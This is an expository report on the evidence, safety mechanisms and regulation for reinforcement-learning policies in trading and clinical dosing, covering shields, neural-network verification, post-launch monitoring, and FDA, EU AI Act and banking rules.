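The most balanced winner earned 191% with a reported Sharpe ratio of 1.08, against 0.056 for the index. The first ratio appears to be yearly and the second daily. An index that rose 164.5% in five years can't have had a yearly ratio of 0.056, but multiplying by √252 to convert a daily ratio to a yearly one gives 0.89, which is plausible. If that is right, the winner's ratio was about 0.2 higher than the index's, and five years of data cannot distinguish that difference from luck.

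The organizers' own experiment gives stronger evidence. From 2021 to 2023, they retrained several policies at regular intervals and tested each on the days that followed. PPO earned 63% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.55, while the Dow earned 19% with a ratio of 0.47. The best of six worthless policies would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.7 over that period, so PPO's result is hard to explain by luck if the researchers tried only the six models in the table.

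Deep Q-networks did less well. The organizers trained them to trade Bitcoin second by second and tested them for 45 minutes. A plain deep Q-network earned 0.34% and two variants earned 0.48%, while Bitcoin rose 0.74%. In a later contest over about two days, Bitcoin fell 7.35%. The 2024 winner gained 0.23% and the 2025 winner lost 0.05%. Both did better than buying and holding Bitcoin, but holding cash would have too.

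A comparison with random trades can show whether a policy has any skill in choosing trades. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested language models that trade shares by swapping each share they chose for a random one from the same sector. The models' results ranked near the middle of the random ones. The paper also examined 9,101 purchases and sales, which gave a narrower margin of error than a single year's profit. Twenty days after a decision, the shares the models had bought were 1.01% ahead of the market and those they had sold were 0.94% ahead. Both groups beat the market because the list contained only companies that are large today, which favours past winners and can make even a random policy look skilful in a backtest.

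### Executing orders and hedging

Reinforcement learning has a more modest use in carrying out orders that someone else has chosen. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares by the end of the day. The state includes the shares left, the time left and the current offers in the market, and the action is how many shares to sell next. Selling fast pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves more time for it to fall for other reasons. The reward compares the price received with a benchmark, such as the price when the order arrived or the day's volume-weighted average price.

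The program cannot choose what to buy or how much, which limits the damage it can do. But its own orders move the price, so past prices do not show what a different schedule would have achieved. The broker faces the same problem as the hospital, but it can run a randomized trial much more quickly.

Suppose the cost of an order, measured against the price when it arrives, has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the order's value, and a new policy saves 0.02%, or $200,000 on every $1 billion traded. Detecting that saving with 80% power takes 2 × 7.85 × (0.5/0.02)², or about 9,800 orders per group. A large broker could collect that many in weeks or months. If the benchmark is instead the day's average price and the standard deviation is 0.1%, about 400 orders per group are enough.

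Banks have deployed such systems. Royal Bank of Canada launched one, Aiden, in 2020 and said it used deep reinforcement learning. A launch shows that a bank trusts a system enough to offer it to clients. To judge how much the system saves those clients in trading costs, an outsider would need the costs of comparable orders that the bank assigned at random to the new system and the old one.

Hedging also has a benchmark, the textbook formula for how many shares to hold. A bank that sells a client an option to buy 100 shares loses money if the share price rises. If the option's value changes by about 50 cents per share for each dollar's change in the share price, the bank can offset the loss by holding 50 shares. That number shifts as the price moves, so the bank has to keep trading, and each trade costs money. The formula ignores these costs, but a learned policy can weigh them against the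 remaining risk. The bank can then compare the policy's costs and largest losses with the formula's.

Researchers at JPMorgan and ETH Zurich named this approach "deep hedging" and published it in 2018. In a simulated market with trading costs, their policy did better than the textbook hedge. Researchers can generate as many price histories as they want in a simulation, so they aren't limited to one. A bank still has to find out whether real prices behave like the simulated ones, especially in a crash, when hedges matter most and past examples are few.

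## Safety limits and monitoring around a learned policy

A fund that cannot prove its trading policy is profitable can still cap how much the policy buys. Separate software enforces the cap, so it holds even if the network learned nothing useful from past prices. Hospitals can limit doses in the same way. Such limits can rule out some of a policy's worst actions, but they don't make the policy good.

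### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, give the standard problem as

maximize the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

The cost might be the number of hours a patient spends with dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose a hospital sets d at one hour and considers three policies:

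| Policy | Hours of low pressure | Average | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour for every patient | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50 hours for 2% of patients, none for the rest | 1 | 20 |
| C | 50 hours for one patient in 1,000, none for the rest | 0.05 | 1 |

All three policies meet the limit, although 50 hours of low pressure would probably kill a patient. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) instead limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same measure for portfolio losses and for the side effects of treatment. Limiting the average over the worst 5% of outcomes to five hours would exclude policy B but not policy C, whose disasters are too rare to raise that average above five hours.

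Developers usually enforce an average limit by adding a penalty to the training objective. The program maximizes reward minus λ times the limited quantity, and λ rises whenever the latest batch of training runs exceeds the limit. Wang and colleagues trained sepsis policies this way in MedGym, their patient simulator. On 70 simulated patients left out of training, a policy shared by all patients kept lactate below 4 mmol/L for an average of 89% of the time, with a standard deviation of 29 points between patients. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 31 points, which occurs only if each patient is either always below the threshold or always above it. Roughly one simulated patient in ten must therefore have spent nearly the whole time above it. The same algorithm without the limit did about as well, at 91%.

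A cost limit also does not constrain anything the developer leaves out of the cost. In MedGym's second setting, acute hypotension, blood pressure that is too high adds to the cost, but pressure that is too low only reduces the reward. The shared policy kept mean pressure at 65 mmHg or above just 53% of the time.

Zhao warns against representing an absolute prohibition only as a large negative reward, because the policy can still violate it when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. If a forbidden dose carries a penalty of 10 points but the network predicts that it will gain 12 points elsewhere, the policy gives the dose.

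### A shield, step by step

A shield blocks forbidden actions whatever reward the network expects from them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to build one and place it between the policy and the world:

1. The developer writes a rule, such as a maximum dose.
2. The developer writes a cautious model of everything that could happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities.
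3. Software finds the safe states, from which the rule can always be kept whatever the model allows to happen.
4. In use, the policy proposes an action.
5. The shield checks that every outcome the model allows leads to another safe state.
6. If the action passes, the shield lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes one that does pass.

A deep Q-network already estimates a value for each action, so the shield can select the highest-valued action that passes its safety check.

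The third step makes the shield look ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could overflow before the valve may close. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

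### An insulin dose and a share order

Suppose a program chooses an insulin dose every hour (the numbers here are invented). The hospital requires that the dose rise by at most 1 unit from one hour to the next and that glucose not fall below 4 mmol/L. Under the model's assumptions, each unit lowers glucose by at most 2 mmol/L in total, and nothing else lowers it.

A patient with a glucose of 10 received 1 unit of insulin an hour ago, and none of it has acted yet. The policy proposes 4 more units. That dose breaks the limit on dose changes, and under the model glucose could fall to 10 − 2 × 5 = 0. With 2 units the lowest possible value is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the shield reduces the dose to 2. At every later decision the shield can withhold insulin, which keeps glucose at 4 or above under the model.

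In the trading example, suppose a fund worth $10 million allows at most $1 million in any one stock. It holds $800,000 of a stock, and the policy orders another $500,000. The shield cuts the order to $200,000. It also has to count orders already sent but not yet filled. Otherwise, several orders could each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

At that point the fund can lose at most $1 million on this share. It could lose far more if ten similar shares, each within its own limit, fell together. The limit would also protect the fund less if the policy sold borrowed shares and later had to buy them back, because a share price has no maximum.

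### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded policy never breaks the rule, that the shield always allows at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model. The proof applies to any network, however poorly trained. The shield has to stay in place after training because the network may still propose forbidden actions.

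The proof fails if something happens that the model excludes. If one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 3 mmol/L instead of 2, the approved dose could bring it down to 1 mmol/L. The same could happen if a nurse stopped the patient's tube feeding.

A safety rule can also be wrong or incomplete. A program that never gave insulin would satisfy both rules while the patient's glucose kept rising. A cap on dose increases can harm a patient who suddenly needs much more of a drug, so doctors need a way to override it.

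Some rules are impossible to guarantee. For example, no combination of fluid and vasopressor is certain to keep a sepsis patient's blood pressure up, so a shield based on a realistic model would have no safe states. A hospital can guarantee limits on the doses it gives much more easily than limits on how patients respond. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with a finite number of states.

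A shield also changes the policy. If it replaces one in five of the network's doses, an evaluation of the network alone no longer describes the treatment patients receive, so the hospital has to evaluate the network and the shield together.

### Verifying the network before use

Formal verification checks the network itself before anyone uses it. The developer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. For a sepsis network, the region might be all patients with a mean blood pressure between 80 and 100 mmHg, and the property might be that the highest vasopressor dose never has the highest Q-value. The software then proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

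One common method works out the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a single input x runs from 0 to 1, and the estimate for a low dose exceeds the estimate for the highest dose by

0.2 + x − max(0, 2x − 1)

The property holds if this is always positive. Considered separately, x is at least 0 and the last term is at most 1, so the difference is at least −0.8. This limit is too low to prove the property because it combines two extremes that never occur together. The software then splits the range of x into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. The lower limit is 0.2 on the pieces from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.875, and 0.075 on the piece from 0.875 to 1. All four limits are positive, which proves the property.

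With 48 inputs, splitting each input's range once would create 2^48 pieces, or about 280 trillion. Verifiers avoid most of these splits, but Marzari and colleagues note that their running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

An annual competition shows what the tools can handle. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 sets. These are some of the 2026 winner's results:

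| Network | Parameters | Input region | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set bounds, two to six variables | 12 of 12 |
| Image classifier, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

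"Solved" includes counterexamples. In the collision-avoidance problems, the tool proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47.

The sepsis-sized network described earlier has about 26,000 parameters, so its size alone should not prevent verification. The range of inputs a proof must cover is a bigger obstacle. Verification tools could probably prove that small measurement errors don't change the dose for one patient. A proof for everyone with normal blood pressure would be much harder, because the other 47 measurements could vary widely. That range would also include combinations no patient could have, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic, and a counterexample among them would mean little.

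Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, which had 3,373 problems, the winner gave one incorrect answer, the runner-up gave none, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A hospital could reduce the risk of a wrong answer by running two independent tools.

Most of these tools check one decision at a time, so they can't detect a series of acceptable fluid doses that adds up to a dangerous total. To verify what happens to the patient over time, the developer again needs a model of how patients respond.

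### Weaning patients from a heart pump

Clinical researchers have combined offline learning with safety limits, though these are usually weaker than a shield. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied records from 379 patients whose hearts pumped too little blood and were assisted by a small mechanical pump. Doctors lower the pump's power in steps as the heart recovers, and the policy chooses among eight power levels.

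The reward includes two penalties. One applies when the pump's power changes by more than two levels at once, in line with the manufacturer's advice to reduce it by two levels at a time. The other applies to combinations of patient state and pump level that are rare in the records.

The researchers tested the policy in a simulator learned from patient records, in runs of six hours:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
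|---|---|---|
| Reward for stable heart rate and blood pressure | 0.557 | 0.687 |
| Penalty for large power changes | 1.79 | 0.018 |
| Weaning score | 0.053 | 0.173 |

Some large changes remained. Each one adds at least three points to the penalty, so an average penalty of 0.018 means they occurred in at most about six of every 1,000 runs. A shield with the same two-level rule would have prevented them all.

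Tumay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the policy's true value. The proof requires the simulator's error to stay below the sum of a constant ε and a term that depends on how common similar cases are in the records. The hospital cannot check this condition for pump levels that doctors seldom chose. The bound is also sensitive to ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ε of 0.001 lowers it by about a tenth of the largest possible return.

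This policy has not been used to treat any patient. Intensive-care doctors have not yet reviewed the definitions of stability and weaning, which the researchers wrote themselves. Abiomed, which makes such heart pumps, partly funded the work.

### Monitoring after launch

Patients, staff and markets change after launch, and a fixed limit does not show whether the policy still works. Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's actions, the outcomes in each patient group, data quality and how often doctors override the advice.

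Changes in the inputs are usually the quickest to detect. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, the average jumps within a day. But a hospital that tests 48 measurements for changes every day at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a day. Testing each at the 0.1% level reduces this to about one every three weeks.

The number of cases needed to detect a rise in a rate from p₀ to p₁, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, is about

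n = ( 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

If doctors normally override 20% of recommendations, a rise to 35% can be detected after about 50 recommendations. The rise could mean the advice has become worse or the patients have changed. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because doctors may trust the program for good reason or may have stopped checking its recommendations.

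Harm to patients takes much longer to detect. For a harm that rises from 1% to 2% of cases, the formula gives

n = (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.84 × 0.14)² / 0.01² ≈ 790

or about 800 cases. The hospital would expect 8 harms at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13 or more. A hospital that treats 20 such patients a week would need 40 weeks, and by then about eight extra patients would have suffered the harm.

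Repeating the same test every week would cause too many false alarms. A running score avoids this. Each harm adds ln(2%/1%), or 0.69, and each case without harm subtracts about 0.01, but the score never goes below zero. The hospital investigates when the score passes a threshold, such as 3. Five harms in quick succession would pass it, so the hospital can detect a sudden large problem before the 800th patient. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

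Sicker patients could also have raised the rate of harm, so an alarm does not show that the policy was the cause. The hospital could continue to assign some patients to standard practice at random and compare their rate of harm with that of patients treated under the policy. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% would take about 1,800 patients in each group.

A fund's profits are an even slower signal, since a Sharpe ratio takes years to measure. The fund therefore has to monitor faster-changing measures, such as trading costs, rejected orders and position sizes, and set a loss limit at which trading stops.

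### Returning to standard practice

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it, so the hospital should decide before launch which alarms suspend the policy and who takes over. Zhao lists review, rollback and a new prospective evaluation as responses to a material change. The hospital can also use a fallback for single decisions, such as passing a patient to a doctor when key measurements are missing or the records contain few similar patients.

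Switching from the learned policy back to the standard protocol can be risky mid-treatment. A patient may be on a vasopressor dose that the protocol would never have reached, and stopping it suddenly could make blood pressure collapse. The fallback needs instructions for moving such patients gradually to ordinary care. A fund faces a similar problem with a large position, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. The fund can immediately stop the policy from opening new positions and have a trader close the old ones over several days, but it can still lose money on them in that time.

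## What regulators ask for

A company often needs a regulator's authorization before it can sell a hospital a dosing program, though the hospital can set its own dose limits and alarms. Regulators require trading firms to test a trading policy, limit its orders and name the people responsible for it, but rarely require them to get approval for that particular policy.

### When advice to a doctor counts as a medical device

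The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors. The exemption, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets, has four conditions:

1. The program does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
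3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the program.

A sepsis policy could fail the first condition if it takes continuous readings from a bedside monitor. The fourth condition is also a problem, because a deep Q-network outputs 25 estimated values without any medical reasons a doctor could check. A program that controls an insulin pump directly fails the third condition because it doesn't advise anyone.

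In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Learned policies usually recommend one dose, so some could benefit. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented them as promoting AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA can change how it interprets and enforces them but cannot remove them.

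### Evidence for an American authorization

A program outside the exemption usually reaches the US market by one of three routes, and FDA staff review the evidence in each. In a 510(k) submission, the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the developer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

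A network that chooses vasopressor doses has no obvious predecessor, and a wrong dose can kill, so it would probably need De Novo authorization or premarket approval. The 510(k) route requires less, because a device can qualify by matching an older one even if it doesn't improve on current care.

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages on managing a device from design through use, including its data, risks and user interface. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even final guidance is a recommendation, and a developer may satisfy the law in another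 way.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A developer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes as part of an earlier submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, recommends three parts. For a sepsis policy they might look like this (the details are invented):

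| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain once a year on new patients, with the same 48 measurements and 25 doses |
| Method for making and testing them | Which records to use, what result a new version must reach, and how to return to the old one |
| Assessment of their impact | Average survival might improve while patients with kidney disease do worse |

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the developer can then make each listed change without a new application, but some other changes still require one. Adding a third drug to the sepsis policy would probably fall outside this plan.

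The 2023 draft recommended a limited number of specific changes that the developer can verify and validate, according to Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023). Validating a change is much easier for a program that finds tumours in scans, because its developer can test each version on new scans with known diagnoses. The developer of a treatment policy has to rely on off-policy evaluation or run another trial for each new version. Some off-policy evaluations of sepsis policies scored random doses above the doctors' own, so a plan that used such an evaluation as its test could allow a harmful update.

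### European device rules and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs treatment decisions is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It is in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as decisions about vasopressor doses seemingly could. The developer must show with clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. An independent organization called a notified body checks this evidence before the product goes on sale and must approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

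The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. A medical device that is itself an AI system counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. Its developer will have to manage risks, document the training data, allow human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. The developer will also have to test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act does not set the thresholds.

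These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

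The details may change again before 2028. The 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements developers can skip because existing product rules already give equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also simplify the device rules and amend the list of product laws that the AI Act refers to.

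Devices on the market before the 2028 date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining, so a developer who regularly retrains a policy can't be sure how long the exemption will last.

### Reinforcement learning in authorized devices

No authorized medical device is publicly known to use reinforcement learning to choose treatments. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices gives each product's name and maker but not its learning method. A summary that mentions only "machine learning" would not show whether a device uses reinforcement learning either.

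Some image-analysis products might already use reinforcement learning. Researchers at Siemens Healthineers, which sells FDA-cleared imaging software, have published a method that uses deep reinforcement learning to find anatomical landmarks in CT scans. A radiologist can check these landmarks against the scan, so authorizing such a product would set little precedent for a dosing policy.

The 2026 European regulation lists the types of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. The list does not name reinforcement learning, but one type, "AI systems that learn from their environment", might cover it.

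### Why a policy that keeps learning is harder to approve

A frozen policy gives the same advice everywhere, so its users can pool their evidence. If 100 hospitals each treat 300 patients with it and no patient suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.01% on the rate of that harm. If each hospital's copy has learned from its own patients, there are 100 different policies, and the limit for each is about 1%.

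Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose an approved plan allows each monthly update to raise the typical dose by up to 5%. After a year, the dose could be about 80% higher than in the version that the regulator reviewed. The plan therefore needs to limit the total change from that version as well as the size of each update.

The chance of accepting a harmful version also grows with each update, as with the monthly tests described earlier. Reusing the same test patients makes this worse, because the developer can gradually fit the policy to them.

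A policy that keeps learning influences its own future data. If an update wrongly stops recommending a dose, doctors will give that dose less often, and the hospital will collect fewer records that could expose the mistake. The AI Act requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. It also lets them make changes without a new assessment if they planned and documented those changes at the first assessment. An American change control plan works in much the same way.

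A regulator can sometimes evaluate the rule a device uses to learn. The iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, adjusts its doses to the wearer over time. Its maker describes the algorithm as adaptive, but it is not known to use reinforcement learning. A 13-week randomized trial with 326 people tested the pump with this adjustment on, so the results covered the adjustment as well as the starting doses. The pump gets frequent feedback on each person because glucose responds within hours. A sepsis treatment policy gets only one survival outcome per patient, and the next patient may be very different.

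A policy that has stopped learning may give outdated advice. Occasional updates, each tested separately, are easier to approve than daily learning and still let the developer keep the policy current.

### Utah's staged pilot

A regulator can also increase a program's independence in stages. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It is not known to use reinforcement learning.

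A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample. If no patient suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

The first figure applies to the AI and the physician together. If the physician rejected four dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, no patient would be harmed, but the AI alone would have made four serious mistakes. The number of rejected prescriptions is therefore more informative at this stage than the number of injured patients. The next 400 patients are treated before the review, so they are a better test of the AI alone. Finding no harm among them would put the AI's rate of harm below about 0.75%.

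Checking weekly samples is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If 0.5% of prescriptions were harmful and the physician checked 20 a week, finding one would take about ten weeks on average. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage. The same stages could reveal frequent and obvious errors in a sepsis policy, but 500 patients are far too few to show whether the policy lowers mortality by two percentage points.

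### Bank guidance on models

American banks used the model risk guidance SR 11-7 for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

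The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes three kinds of evidence:

- Conceptual soundness means that the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, for example in a backtest.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as markets, clients and products change.

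The bank arranges these checks itself. The reviewers should be objective experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes. They normally finish before anyone uses the model, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if it takes extra care, such as by limiting its use. If performance deteriorates, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. The guidance does not require a regulator to approve each new version.

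The regulators now put less weight on a model's theory than they did in 2011, when they wrote that published research and sound industry practice should generally support it. Their 2026 text says that examining the theory "may be important for some models", but that comparing a model with others or studying how it reaches its results may be more practical.

It is unclear how far SR 26-2 applies to reinforcement learning. The guidance covers ordinary quantitative models but excludes generative and "agentic" AI, and it does not define "agentic". A deep Q-network that estimates the value of 27 possible trades looks like a quantitative model, but if it also places orders without human approval, a bank could argue that it is agentic. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems, and KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models,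 including agentic ones.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate required capital, and it covers all of those banks' models. The regulator expects each bank to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have people independent of the developers validate them. When judging complexity, a bank can consider how hard a model is to explain, so a deep Q-network would probably get a closer review than a simple formula. Validators are also expected to review significant changes to models, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole system of controls.

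### Limits on automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, whether for themselves or for a client such as a hedge fund. The broker must have controls that block orders above credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker generally has to control these limits directly, so a fund could not let its learned policy raise them. The broker reviews the controls every year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule. The Commission and the industry's own regulator can inspect the controls.

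The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's risk controls to work whatever a trading policy does. It does not require anyone to show that the policy is profitable or well trained, or to get new approval when a fund retrains it. In 2012, a faulty software release at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. Its software did not use machine learning, but a badly trained policy could make the same kind of mistake.

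The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, also require a firm to test a new algorithm away from the live market before using it, and to check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must then introduce it with limits on the number of instruments it trades, the size of its orders and the positions it can build up. Staff must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and the monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds.

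Each year the firm's risk managers write a validation report, and senior management approves it. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. This test can show that the software can handle a busy day, but not that the policy makes good decisions on one. National regulators can ask for details of the strategies, limits and tests.

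RTS 6 also requires a person chosen by senior management to authorize each substantial update. Retraining that noticeably changes a policy's trades would probably count as one. A firm that retrains its policy every night could therefore need a new authorization each time, unless it can show that the changes are not substantial.

The AI Act adds few requirements for trading, because trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list does include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

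### The five claims compared with the rules

The opening section distinguished five claims that a developer might call a guarantee. The table shows the closest legal requirement or official expectation for each:

| Claim | Medicine | Banking and trading |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds a near-best policy | None | None |
| The policy has a stated value | Evidence for the claimed performance; declared accuracy in the EU from 2028 | Banks compare outputs with real outcomes |
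| It beats current practice | Not always; benefits must outweigh risks, or the device must match an older one | None |
| A rare harm stays below a stated rate | Risk management, with no single maximum rate | Limits on orders, and a way to stop trading |
| The result holds after launch | Monitoring, and review of important changes | Monitoring, yearly reviews and checks of important changes |

Trading rules do not require a program to make a profit because their main purpose is to protect the market and other investors. A fund is allowed to lose its clients' money with a poor policy as long as it stays within its limits and has described the risks honestly. Medical regulators ask for evidence of benefit because the patient bears the consequences and usually can't judge the program.

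None of these rules requires a sample-complexity theorem, which is a proof of how much data a learning method needs, so the lack of one is not a legal barrier. Lin and colleagues may still be right that stronger theory would reassure some users. A developer could include a theorem in the evidence that a bank's model is conceptually sound, but it would be useful only if its assumptions held for the bank's data and its bound were small enough to be informative. The 2023 bound was far too large to be informative in the sepsis problem. A proof about a shield would be more useful to a regulator, because it covers the product that people will use and states a limit that inspectors can test.
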